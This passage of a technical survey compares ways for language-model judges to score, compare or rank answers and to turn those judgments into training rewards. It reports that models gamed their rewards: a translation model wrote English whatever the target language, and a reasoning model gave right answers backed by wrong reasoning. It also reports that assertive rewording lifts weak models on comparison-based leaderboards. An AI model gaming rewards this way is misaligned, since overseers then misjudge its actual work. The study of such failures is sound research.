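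Maskin proves that the expected gap between two candidates is larger when more candidates are ranked between them, if nothing known in advance distinguishes the candidates. For example, if the qualities of four candidates are independent random numbers between 0 and 100, neighbours in the ranking are 20 points apart on average, and first and last are 60 points apart. Maskin therefore proposes a weaker independence condition, under which the overall order of two candidates may also depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies both this condition and several standard ones, such as treating all voters and all candidates equally.

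The running example shows how this inference can fail. A and B are about 30 points apart when no system comes between them and three points apart when two do. B, C and D perform so similarly that they are neighbours in every list, so the presence of C and D between A and B indicates very little about the gap. Maskin's premise is plausible for a pool of unrelated systems, but much less so for a pool containing several versions of the same model.

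Fixing the pool in advance stops developers from adding weak copies once the evaluation has begun, and it means every prompt compares the same systems. But the initial choice of pool can still change the winner. An evaluator who fixed the pool at A and B would name A, while one who included all four would name B. Limiting each developer to one entry makes clones less likely, though it wouldn't help if B, C and D came from three developers whose systems happen to behave alike.

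## What experiments comparing the methods found

Most experiments compare pointwise scoring with pairwise comparison. Fewer experiments test listwise ranking, and several of those use search results instead of model answers. The findings conflict, partly because the best method depends on the judge and partly because the experiments measure success differently.

### Lists of model answers

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested all three formats. When GPT-4o ranked answers directly in a list, it put the better answer of a pair first 86.1%, 69.9% and 86.8% of the time on three datasets.

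The third dataset was MT-Bench, whose labels come from people. GPT-4o reached about 83% there when it scored each answer alone and 87.3% when it compared answers in pairs. Seeing a rival answer thus raised its result by about four percentage points, but seeing several rivals instead of one made almost no difference. The result on the first dataset is less convincing because GPT-4o supplied the labels. Direct lists also showed more position bias than the other formats.

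The smaller judges, which didn't rank lists, often did better with scores than with pairs.

In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) tested judging answers as a list, using 13 small models with at most 8 billion parameters each. For each of 1,313 prompts from the benchmark RewardBench 2, the judge had to find the one preferred answer among four. These are the accuracies for some of the judges, in percent.

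| Judge | Scores | Pairs | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5 | 23.2 | 29.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.9 | 27.3 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.7 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |
| Average of all 13 | 17.3 | 19.7 | 21.0 |

Random guessing would get 25%, so on average all three methods did worse than chance. A judge can fall this far below chance if many of its replies are tied or unusable, or if it tends to prefer worse answers. Lists did slightly better on average, but results differed greatly between models. Lists were the best method for five judges, scores for another five and pairs for three.

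In the same study, five of the judges picked the best of up to 16 answers, all written by one model. Scoring the answers one at a time worked better than ranking them in a list or comparing them in pairs, which sometimes led to worse choices as the number of candidates grew. Answers from a single model tend to be very similar, so a small judge may struggle to tell them apart in a long list.

### Lists of search results

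Search researchers have long believed that language models rank documents better than they score them. *Likert or Not* argues that earlier tests were unfair to scoring, because the judge could often only mark a document as relevant or irrelevant. The paper compares ranking documents in lists with scoring them on scales of 2 to 11 grades. The judge saw documents from the top 100 results for each query, and for the lists, it ranked them in overlapping batches. GPT-4o's average search quality across ten public datasets was as follows, where 100 is a perfect top ten:

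| Method | Search quality |
|---|---|
| Scores, 2 grades | 52.7 |
| Scores, 3 grades | 55.8 |
| Scores, 5 grades | 56.8 |
| Scores, 7 grades | 57.4 |
| Scores, 11 grades | 57.1 |
| Lists | 58.5 |

Going from two grades to seven closed about four-fifths of the gap, and going from seven to 11 did not narrow it further. The study then tested three other large models from 2024 with 11 grades. Lists were significantly better in 9 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, all on the same three datasets. Lists were also ahead on average, and some of the non-significant differences may still be real. They used about 3.4 times as many tokens.

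The models may also have seen the public datasets during training. If a model has memorised which documents are relevant, both methods will do well and the difference between them will shrink. The study therefore included two new datasets about US tax law, whose labels experts finished only after the models' training data ended. Lists were significantly better on these datasets in nearly every case, although the advantage was small for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Memorisation may explain why the public datasets gave different results, but lists may also suit tax questions better.

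Asking for scores along with the order hardly changed the order. But the scores from lists were worse than pointwise scores at separating relevant from irrelevant documents in 15 or 17 of the 40 combinations, depending on the measure, and better in only 10. For someone who needs a usable score for each document, scoring them separately would usually have worked at least as well.

Newer models gave mixed results in *長文脈 LLMによるゼロショット文書ランキングにおけるランキング手法とモデル規模が有効性・効率性に与える影響*, a study from the Japanese company LINE Yahoo by 沖本, 中野 and 官上 (2026). They showed each of 11 models 100 shuffled passages in one call and asked either for an order or for a grade from 0 to 5 for each passage. The model sees all the passages in both cases, so this tests whether the form of the reply matters and isn't a test of pointwise scoring. A third method ranked overlapping lists of 20 passages. The table gives search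 quality for four of the models.

| Model | Order, all 100 | Grades, all 100 | Order, lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.9 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 49.7 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 56.5 | 67.2 |

Three of the five commercial models did better when asked for an order, and two when asked for grades. Five of the six open-weight models did better with grades, by as much as 20 points. Some of these models failed when they had to write out 100 labels. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, kept repeating "1". 沖本 and colleagues suggest that grading is an easier task and that its output format is easier to produce. All 11 models did best with the lists of 20, though for Gemini 3 Flash the difference was negligible. The study used a single dataset. It also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so its results may not hold for a judge that reasons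 before it replies.

### Overall and within-prompt correlation

Evaluators often check a judge by correlating its scores with human scores across many prompts. This correlation can be misleading if they want to use the judge to choose between answers to the same prompt.

Suppose a judge can tell how good the answers to a prompt are on average, but can't tell them apart. In the running example, it gives all four answers to prompt 1 a score of 64.5 and all four answers to prompt 4 a score of 72.5. Its scores have a correlation of 0.41 with the true qualities, even though it can only pick a winner at random. The *within-prompt correlation* avoids this problem by subtracting each prompt's average from both the judge's scores and the reference scores before correlating them.

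Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. The overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. About four-fifths of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts, so it did not affect which answer to a prompt was best.

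To measure how useful the scores were for choosing an answer, Landesberg calculated the share of the possible gain that the judge captured:

captured gain = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best picks − random picks)

Each term is the average quality of the chosen answers. In the running example, random picks average 68.8 and the best picks average 84.6. The pointwise judge that rounded its scores picks A's answer on the first three prompts and guesses on the other two, for an average of 84.0. It finds the best answer only 70% of the time but captures 96% of the gain, because its wrong guesses are only slightly worse than the best answers. Always using the answer from B, the Borda winner, would capture −10% of the gain, since B's answers average 67.2, which is lower than the average for random picks.

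In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 captured 21% of the possible gain and found the best answer 31.6% of the time. It used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time, while 16% of pairs tied in the reference scores.

Other judges did better and worse on a sample of 500 prompts, again with pointwise scores.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Captured gain |
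|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had a slightly higher overall correlation than GPT-4.1-mini but a lower within-prompt correlation. Claude still captured a little more of the gain, so neither correlation fully replaces a direct test of the judge's choices.

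The other answers in a test also affect how good the judge looks. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its captured gain from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at telling the four original answers apart. Adjusting the judges' scores to match the reference scale, while keeping their order, raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across the five judges but had almost no effect on the captured gain.

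### When comparing in pairs helped

If a judge can tell two answers apart but gives them the same score, a direct comparison should reveal the difference. Landesberg tested this in several ways, but none of the tests used longer lists.

| Test | Judge | Size | Gain from scores | Gain from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two | GPT-5 | 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of four, some pairs missing | GPT-5 | 3,741 prompts | 20.7% | 51.3% |
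| Best of four, every pair | GPT-4.1-mini | 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best of four, every pair | GPT-5 | 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In the first test, GPT-5 gave the two answers equal scores 59.8% of the time, but declared a tie in only 3.9% of direct comparisons. When the scores tied but the reference did not, GPT-5's direct choice matched the reference 78.5% of the time. The match rate was 94.1% when the reference showed a large difference between the answers and 66.3% when it showed a small one. The sample included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised the captured gain, but both methods judged the same pairs.

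The second test converted pairwise verdicts into Borda points. The result is promising but rough. Hardly any prompt had verdicts for all six pairs, so an answer's total depended partly on which other answers it was compared with.

In the last two tests, the judges compared every pair. For both judges, comparisons did worse than scores and used more than twice as many tokens. Landesberg concludes that comparisons help only if the judge is accurate enough at making them.

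These two samples are small, and some of their results are hard to reconcile with the larger tests. GPT-5 captured 79.8% of the gain with scores here, compared with about 21% on the main set of prompts. GPT-4.1-mini captured 26.2%, compared with 43.6% on the sample of 500. The larger tests are better evidence that comparisons can recover differences that scores miss, but the smaller ones suggest this may not hold for sets of four.

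Breaking ties isn't enough to make scoring accurate. On a sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg had GPT-5 score every answer five times and averaged the results. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Many of the formerly tied answers must have ended up in the wrong order.

### Comparisons and superficial style

A judge that rarely declares a tie will also choose between equally good answers, and it has to base that choice on something other than their quality.

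Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, compared scoring answers separately with judging them in pairs. They used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all the rules, then rewrote them to be more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without breaking any. Four open-weight judges had to assess only whether the answers followed the formatting rules, so the two versions should have tied. The judges gave both versions the same score 85% to 93% of the time when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. They made each comparison in both orders, so simple position bias can't explain the result. The larger judges favored assertiveness most, while the smaller ones often preferred elaborate wording.

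In a second test, on MT-Bench, another model rewrote the answer that the judge had judged worse. The judge then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers, but in only 9% when it scored them. The three styles had almost the same effect.

Tripathi and colleagues see this as evidence that scores are more robust. But scores on a seven-point scale may also be too coarse to register small changes. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never switch its preference but would be useless. The rewriting may also have actually improved some of the MT-Bench answers, and there was no program to check their quality.

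The results of a third test partly address the objection about coarse scores. The judges evaluated an answer that followed all the formatting rules and one that broke one, two or three of them. Both methods usually identified the better answer with the original wording. When the worse answer was reworded to sound more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two rules. Scores remained about as accurate as before, so they weren't simply failing to register differences.

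This also lets people manipulate a leaderboard. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but moved less in one based on scores. Jeong, Park and colleagues found in *The Comparative Trap* that comparing two answers directly strengthens judges' preference for long answers and an authoritative tone.

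Both studies focus on pairs, and a longer list could make the effect stronger or weaker. Tripathi and colleagues ran a small test with lists of three, but to study a different problem. Two Llama 3 models ranked a pair of answers together with a third, then ranked the same pair, in the same places in the prompt, with a different third answer.

| Judge | Order reversed, third answer shown last | Order reversed, third answer shown first |
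|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Here, adding a third answer changed the judge's own preference between the other two, as well as the Borda totals. Some of the reversals may mean only that the two answers were very close. The larger model was more stable, but it still reversed its preference in about one case in seven when the added answer came first.

### Five formats on the same answers

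*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, had three judges assess the same 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts in five formats. In the three pointwise formats, the judge accepted or rejected each answer, scored it from 1 to 5, or scored it from 0 to 100. In the other two, the judge compared each answer with an anchor, or compared every pair of answers to a prompt in a tournament. The study didn't include listwise ranking. It used GPT-4's earlier scores for the answers as the reference, so the results measure agreement with another model.

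On the scale from 0 to 100, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, mostly multiples of five. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculate the *effective number of levels*:

effective levels = 1 / (probability that two random answers get the same score)

The number of effective levels in a judge's scores is 1 divided by the probability that two random answers tie. If a judge gives half of all answers a 4, a quarter a 3 and a quarter a 5, that probability is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375, which gives about 2.7 effective levels. By this measure, the scale from 0 to 100 had 7 to 10 levels and the scale from 1 to 5 had 3 to 4. The longer scale was two to three times as fine, though it has about 20 times as many possible scores.

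These results are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the stronger judges. Choosing at random would give 35.7% top-1 agreement, because the reference had some ties for first place.

| Format | Effective levels | Ties for first place | Tau-a | Tau-b | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2.0 | 78% | 0.222 | 0.548 | 50.5% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 60% | 0.344 | 0.527 | 58.2% |
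| Score from 0 to 100 | 7.0 | 45% | 0.384 | 0.515 | 60.7% |
| Comparison with an anchor | 2.7 | 23% | 0.315 | 0.401 | 52.6% |
| Tournament | 13.8 | 5% | 0.304 | 0.336 | 54.4% |

The format determined how often scores tied, almost regardless of the judge. Accepting or rejecting each answer left a tie for first place on 77% to 78% of prompts for all three judges, so most final choices were random. The scale from 0 to 100 agreed with the reference on the top answer most often for all three. The tournament had far fewer ties but agreed with the reference less often, so it ranked many answers in the wrong order.

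### Why tau-a and tau-b disagree

The two versions of Kendall's tau in the table almost reverse the order of the three pointwise formats. Tau-a is the version defined earlier, which divides by the number of all pairs, *n₀*. Tau-b divides by a smaller number when there are ties, which raises the result:

τ_b = (alike − opposite) / √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂))

Here *n₁* is the number of pairs that the judge ties and *n₂* is the number that the reference ties.

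In an example from Gondara and colleagues, the true order of three items is X, Y, Z, and the judge accepts X and Y but rejects Z. The judge orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties X with Y.

- τ_a = 2/3, or about 0.67
- τ_b = 2/√((3 − 1)(3 − 0)), or about 0.82

Someone who wants one answer has to break the tie between X and Y at random, and gets the best answer only half the time. Tau is 1 if the random choice is right and 1/3 if it is wrong, because one of the three pairs is then reversed. The average is 2/3, the same as tau-a. Tau-a therefore measures how good the order is on average after random tie-breaking, while tau-b gives the judge credit for leaving the hard pair undecided.

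Tau-a still covers the whole order, so an evaluator who only needs the winner should check top-1 agreement or the captured gain directly.

### Slot bias in the tournament

The tournament's weak result doesn't show that comparisons are worse than scores, because Gondara and colleagues had the judges compare each pair only once and always showed first whichever answer came earlier in the dataset. The dataset's first answer therefore appeared first in all its comparisons, while the last answer never did.

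To measure the resulting bias, they compared 500 answers per judge with an anchor in both orders. A verdict ran from +2, if the judge thought the first answer much better, to −2, if it thought the second much better. They treated each verdict as the sum of a preference for the candidate, *q*, and a preference for the first slot, *b*:

verdict with the candidate first = q + b

verdict with the candidate second = −q + b

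If the judge rates whichever answer appears first as slightly better both times, the verdicts are +1 and +1. Then *q* is 0 and *b* is 1, which indicates position bias and no preference between the two answers.

The average *b* was −0.33 for DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 9B, a moderate preference for the second slot, and +0.89 for Nemotron 3 Nano, a strong preference for the first. The judges also compared 4,000 answers with exact copies. DeepSeek returned a tie 95.8% of the time, Qwen 99.6%, and Nemotron only 42.3%.

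Because the order was fixed, these preferences affected which answers won. On prompts with four answers, the answer in each place in the dataset should have won about 25% of the time. DeepSeek picked the last answer 44.6% of the time, and Nemotron picked the first 67.5% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders would have removed much of this bias but required twice as many comparisons. The study didn't do this, so we can't tell from it how well a properly balanced tournament would have done.

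The tournament also did badly on correlation across the whole pool, where DeepSeek reached 0.28, compared with 0.72 for scores from 0 to 100. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because win rates don't reflect how strong each prompt's set of answers was. Tau-a is a fairer test because Gondara and colleagues calculated it within each prompt, and the gap there was much smaller (0.304 compared with 0.384).

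### Differences that disappeared after training

Gondara and colleagues then tested whether the choice of format mattered when selecting examples to train another model. They used DeepSeek's judgments to pick the best answer to each prompt, then kept the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those answers. They trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on each selection, repeating the training three times. Four other judges compared the trained models' answers with good reference answers on 300 new prompts.

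Selecting examples with a judge generally worked better than selecting them at random. When half of the answers were kept, selecting by scores from 1 to 5 raised the win rate by 5 to 11 percentage points over random selection, depending on the evaluating judge. Selecting by scores from 0 to 100 raised it by 4 to 9 points. Adjusting for the length and formatting of the answers barely changed these gains.

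No format beat another according to more than one of the four evaluating judges, even though the formats selected mostly different examples. When the experimenters kept 10% of the answers, two formats shared only about 2% of their combined selections. Many different selections may be good enough to improve on random ones. If so, the exact order of the candidates matters less than the agreement figures suggest.

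The experiment was too small to show that the formats are equivalent. It could reliably detect differences of about 3 to 5 percentage points in the win rate, and its confidence intervals included differences of at least 6 points. Accept-or-reject verdicts did slightly worse than scores from 1 to 5 in all 12 combinations of evaluating judge and selection size, which fits their weaker agreement with the reference. DeepSeek's slot bias also affected the tournament's selections, and the final step, which kept the top answers across all prompts, put the tournament at a further disadvantage.

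## Ranks and scores as a training reward

Gondara and colleagues used judgments once, to pick examples before training. *Reinforcement learning* needs them throughout training, because the model keeps writing new answers and each one needs a reward. That reward can come from a score or a rank.

### How GRPO uses rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used training method that came out of DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning in 2024. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead has the model write several answers to the same prompt, often eight, and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each answer then gets an *advantage*:

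advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the answer, and a negative one lowers it. GRPO also limits how much each update can change the model and usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantages the same if every reward in a group is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. A judge that marks every answer 20 points too low therefore does not change the advantages. But a pointwise judge that is stricter in one call than in the next still distorts them, because the error differs between answers in the same group.

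Suppose the four answers to each prompt in the running example came from one model in training, and their rewards were their true qualities.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, quality | 90 | 60 | 57 | 51 |
| Prompt 1, advantage | 1.69 | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.90 |
| Prompt 4, quality | 71 | 74 | 73 | 72 |
| Prompt 4, advantage | −1.34 | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

A's 30-point lead over B on prompt 1 becomes an advantage gap of 1.99, while B's three-point lead over A on prompt 4 becomes a gap of 2.68. So even with perfect scores, the advantages don't reflect which prompts had large differences in quality. The only further information lost by using ranks is the relative spacing within each group. On prompt 4 the qualities are evenly spaced, so ranks would give exactly the same advantages.

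### Uneven scores and tied scores

The spacing matters a lot when one answer stands out. Suppose four answers get rewards of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.90.

| Reward | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from scores | −0.61 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 1.73 |
| Advantage from ranks | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

With scores, training reinforces only the excellent answer. With ranks, it also reinforces the third answer, which is barely better than the worst.

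But if the 0.90 was a misjudgment, using ranks reduces its effect. The difference between using scores and using ranks is small with four answers but grows with the size of the group. In a group of 16, one answer that scores far above 15 equal ones gets an advantage of 3.87 from its score, whereas first place in an evenly spaced ranking gets 1.63.

Scores have the opposite problem when they tie. The pointwise judge that rounded its scores gave all four answers to prompt 4 a 7, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Near-ties can be worse. If the judge gives 8, 8, 8 and 7, the last answer gets an advantage of −1.73, even if it lost the point by chance.

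A judge that ranks four answers in the order B, C, D, A gives the model something to learn from only if the judge can detect one-point differences. If the judge is guessing, the advantages are just as large, but their directions are random.

### Converting scores into ranks

The simplest way to get a rank reward is to keep an ordinary reward model, which scores each answer separately, and sort its scores. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, do this, so no judge ever ranks the group. In a group of *G* answers, the one at rank *r* gets

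advantage = 2 − 4(r − 1) / (G − 1)

Four answers get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. Choi and colleagues argue that reward models should be better at identifying the better answer than at estimating how much better it is, because they learn from choices between pairs of answers.

The comparison of GOPO with GRPO used Qwen3 models of three sizes, with the same reward model for both methods and eight answers per prompt. GPT-5 compared the two trained models' outputs at matching training steps. With the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of the comparisons on summarising posts and 46% to 59% on general chat. It also reached GRPO's best reward on held-out prompts in about half the steps.

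The use of ranks may not fully explain this speed. Choi and colleagues calculate that the average squared advantage is 1 under GRPO and 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) under GOPO. With eight answers that is 1.71, so a typical GOPO advantage is about 31% larger. Larger advantages can speed up training by themselves. They also make the penalty for drifting from the starting model relatively weaker, and the GOPO models did drift faster. Running GRPO with its advantages enlarged by 31% would have separated the effect of ranks from the effect of larger advantages.

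### Having the judge rank the group

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, had a judge rank the answers itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about images, using a program that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program can't detect bad reasoning. In one example, the model's reasoning arrived at −11, but the model answered 10 and received the full reward.

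One remedy, the *groupwise ranking reward*, has the judge gpt-oss-20b read all the correct answers to a prompt in one call and rank their reasoning, with ties allowed. Each correct answer receives a reward of 1, plus its win rate within the list, minus the average win rate of 0.5. Wrong answers receive 0.

Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and the judge ranks one of these first, two tied in the middle and one last. Their rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.79, 0.89, 0.89 and 0, while the wrong answers get −0.89. Training therefore discourages the wrong answers but neither reinforces nor discourages the correct answer with the weakest reasoning.

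The table shows average results on five benchmarks, in percent. The last column counts only correct answers whose reasoning supports them. The process reward model marks each step of the reasoning as right or wrong.

| Training reward | Correct | Correct, with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0 | 47.3 |
| Correctness only | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| Correctness + process reward model | 49.1 | 46.8 |
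| Correctness + pointwise judge | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Correctness + groupwise ranking | 55.9 | 54.7 |

Training on correctness alone produced more correct answers, but almost all of the gain came from answers whose reasoning didn't support them. Using the judge to score or rank answers largely fixed this, and ranking did better than scoring.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of ranking versus scoring, because only the ranking prompt included the reference answer. The pointwise judge also scored wrong answers, so a wrong answer with convincing reasoning could earn up to 1 point, as much as a correct answer with worthless reasoning.

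Jia and colleagues also measured how stable the rewards were by judging the same answers to 500 prompts four times. The average variance was 0.026 with pointwise judging and 0.016 with joint ranking. Joint ranking holds every answer in a group to the same standard, which should make the rewards more stable. But variance also depends on how widely a method spreads its rewards, and wrong answers always get a ranking reward of zero. The figures therefore probably exaggerate how much more consistent the judge is when it ranks answers together.

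The method of converting ranks into rewards mattered less. Four conversions, including one that favoured the top places much more strongly, gave between 53.2% and 54.7% on the stricter measure, and all four beat the pointwise judge.

### Joint scores for translation

A judge can also rank a group and keep some information about how far apart the outputs are in quality. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge that reads up to four translations together, compares them in writing, ranks them and then gives each a score. The scores must match the ranking and serve as the reward. Their setup also appears to skip GRPO's division by the standard deviation, in which case small score differences would produce small updates.

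Two judge models gave the maximum score more often when they scored translations one at a time than when they scored them together. Across seven test sets, the share of translations with the maximum score fell from 28–64% to 22–40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with joint scoring, and from 19–47% to 3–13% for DeepSeek-R1. Gemini's accuracy at ordering pairs rose from 56.2% to 70.1%. Some of this gain must come from breaking ties, because a tie counted as an error whenever the reference ranked one translation higher.

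Yang and colleagues then trained a translation model with different rewards and had gpt-oss-120b score the results out of 100.

| Training reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Pointwise judge | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
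| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The pointwise judge's reward failed for translation out of English, because the model learned to write English whatever the target language was. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high rewards without doing the task. A judge that sees the translations together can detect the problem if at least one of them is in the right language.

But separate scoring doesn't always fail like this. BLEURT, an automatic metric, also scores each translation separately, by comparing it with a human one, and its results were only slightly worse than GRRM's. However, it needs a human translation of every training sentence.

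### Building the order from pairs

A judge can also produce a rank reward without seeing the whole group at once, by comparing two answers at a time, as in *RRC*. One version compares every pair in the group and gives each answer a reward proportional to its Borda total, the number of comparisons it wins. If the verdicts form a cycle, a procedure based on Kemeny's rule resolves it. The other version compares each answer with eight fixed anchors that a reference model wrote in advance, and counts how many the answer beats.

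The baseline used the same kind of judge but based its reward on the probability that the judge would prefer the answer to one the model had written by always choosing the most likely token. When a judge reasons before it replies, this probability tends to be near 0 or 1, so it gives little information about how much better an answer is.

With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was 35.8% with the baseline, 38.7% when the reward was wins within the group and 39.4% when it was wins against anchors. Taking the majority of eight verdicts on each pair raised the last two to 40.0% and 41.3%. In a test with a smaller judge, Wang and colleagues gave the baseline as many judge calls as their own method. The baseline reached 32.8%, compared with 36.4% for wins within the group, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

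Anchors don't necessarily save calls. Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers takes 28 calls, while comparing each answer with eight anchors takes 64. For a group of this size, anchors save calls only if there are three or fewer of them.

### Reusing earlier answers as anchors

*RankBuffer* (2026) describes a way to get a complete order with less compute. For each prompt, it stores a few earlier answers, sorted from worst to best. The judge places each new answer among them in a separate call, as in LINKAGE, and then ranks new answers against each other only if they landed in the same gap. The answers get evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1 based on the final order.

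The stored answers, or anchors, change as the model improves. A new answer that beats them all becomes the top anchor, and when many new answers fall between two neighboring anchors, an extra anchor is added in the middle. An anchor is removed if no new answer lands near it for three passes through the data, unless it is the best or the worst. The average number of anchors per prompt grew from 4 to about 7.5 over four passes.

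The study trained Qwen3-8B with eight answers per prompt and averaged its scores on four benchmarks of open-ended tasks.

| Reward | Average score | Judge calls (thousands) | Judge tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, with GRPO | 53.1 | 31 | 25 |
| Pointwise, best variant | 53.4 | 31 | 24 |
| RRC, wins within the group | 57.7 | 104 | 201 |
| RRC, wins against anchors | 51.6 | 219 | 201 |
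| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 37 | 89 |
| RankBuffer, without ranking inside gaps | 54.3 | 31 | 74 |

RankBuffer did almost as well as the best ranking method while using less than half as many tokens. It needed only slightly more calls than pointwise scoring but about three and a half times as many tokens, largely because the judge rereads the anchors each time it places a new answer. The paper reports identical token counts for the two RRC versions, although one made twice as many calls, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

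Most of the benefit over pointwise scoring disappeared when answers in the same gap were tied. This suggests that the fine distinctions helped the model, at least in getting higher scores from this judge. The same Qwen3 model was the judge in training and in the final evaluation, so some of the improvement may be specific to how that model judges answers. This is a concern because Tripathi and colleagues found that comparisons can make a judge more sensitive to superficial style.

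The poor result for RRC's anchor version contradicts Wang and colleagues, who found it at least as good as counting wins within the group. The rerun used seven answers from a public dataset as anchors instead of answers from a reference model. The trained model probably became too good for these anchors. Once every answer in a group beats all seven, the answers tie and the model learns nothing from them. Consistent with this, *RankBuffer* reports that, by the end of training, 82% of the anchors in the top tenth of the quality range were answers that had beaten all the existing anchors.

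### When the whole group is bad, or good enough

A rank reward can't signal that all the answers to a prompt are bad, or that all are good enough. The table shows what each method does in these two cases if the answers still differ a little.

| Method | How it gets the order | All bad | All good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOPO | Sorts a reward model's scores | Reinforces the best | Discourages the worst |
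| Groupwise ranking reward | Judge ranks the correct answers together | No update if all are wrong | Discourages the worst, unless the judge ties them |
| GRRM | Judge ranks and scores the group | Reinforces the best | Discourages the worst, unless the judge ties them |
| RRC, within the group | Judge compares pairs | Reinforces the best | Discourages the worst |
| RRC, with anchors | Judge compares answers with anchors | No update if none beats an anchor | No update if all beat every anchor |
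| RankBuffer | Judge places answers among anchors, then ranks within gaps | Reinforces the best | Discourages the worst |

RankBuffer's anchors show the judge how good a group is, but the reward depends only on the order within the group. The worst of eight answers gets a reward of −1 even if all eight rank above every anchor.

Reinforcing the best of a bad group is often reasonable, because it makes better answers more likely. It goes wrong when all the answers share a fault. If all four translations are in English, the most fluent one gets a positive advantage, and the model becomes more likely to write English. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reward the best of several poor translations, and leave adding absolute standards to future work. When every answer in a group is good, the model may learn the judge's minor preferences or random errors.

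Going back to pointwise scores wouldn't solve this, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean from them too. An absolute standard helps only if it changes the differences within the group or prevents the update. The correctness check in the groupwise ranking reward does both. It ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and when all the answers are wrong, they all get 0 and the model doesn't change.

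Open-ended tasks have no such check, but a pointwise judge could serve as one by giving every answer below a minimum standard the same low reward and leaving the rest to be ranked. The judge's scores would need to be accurate only near that threshold, and a single threshold is much easier to calibrate against human ratings than a whole scale.
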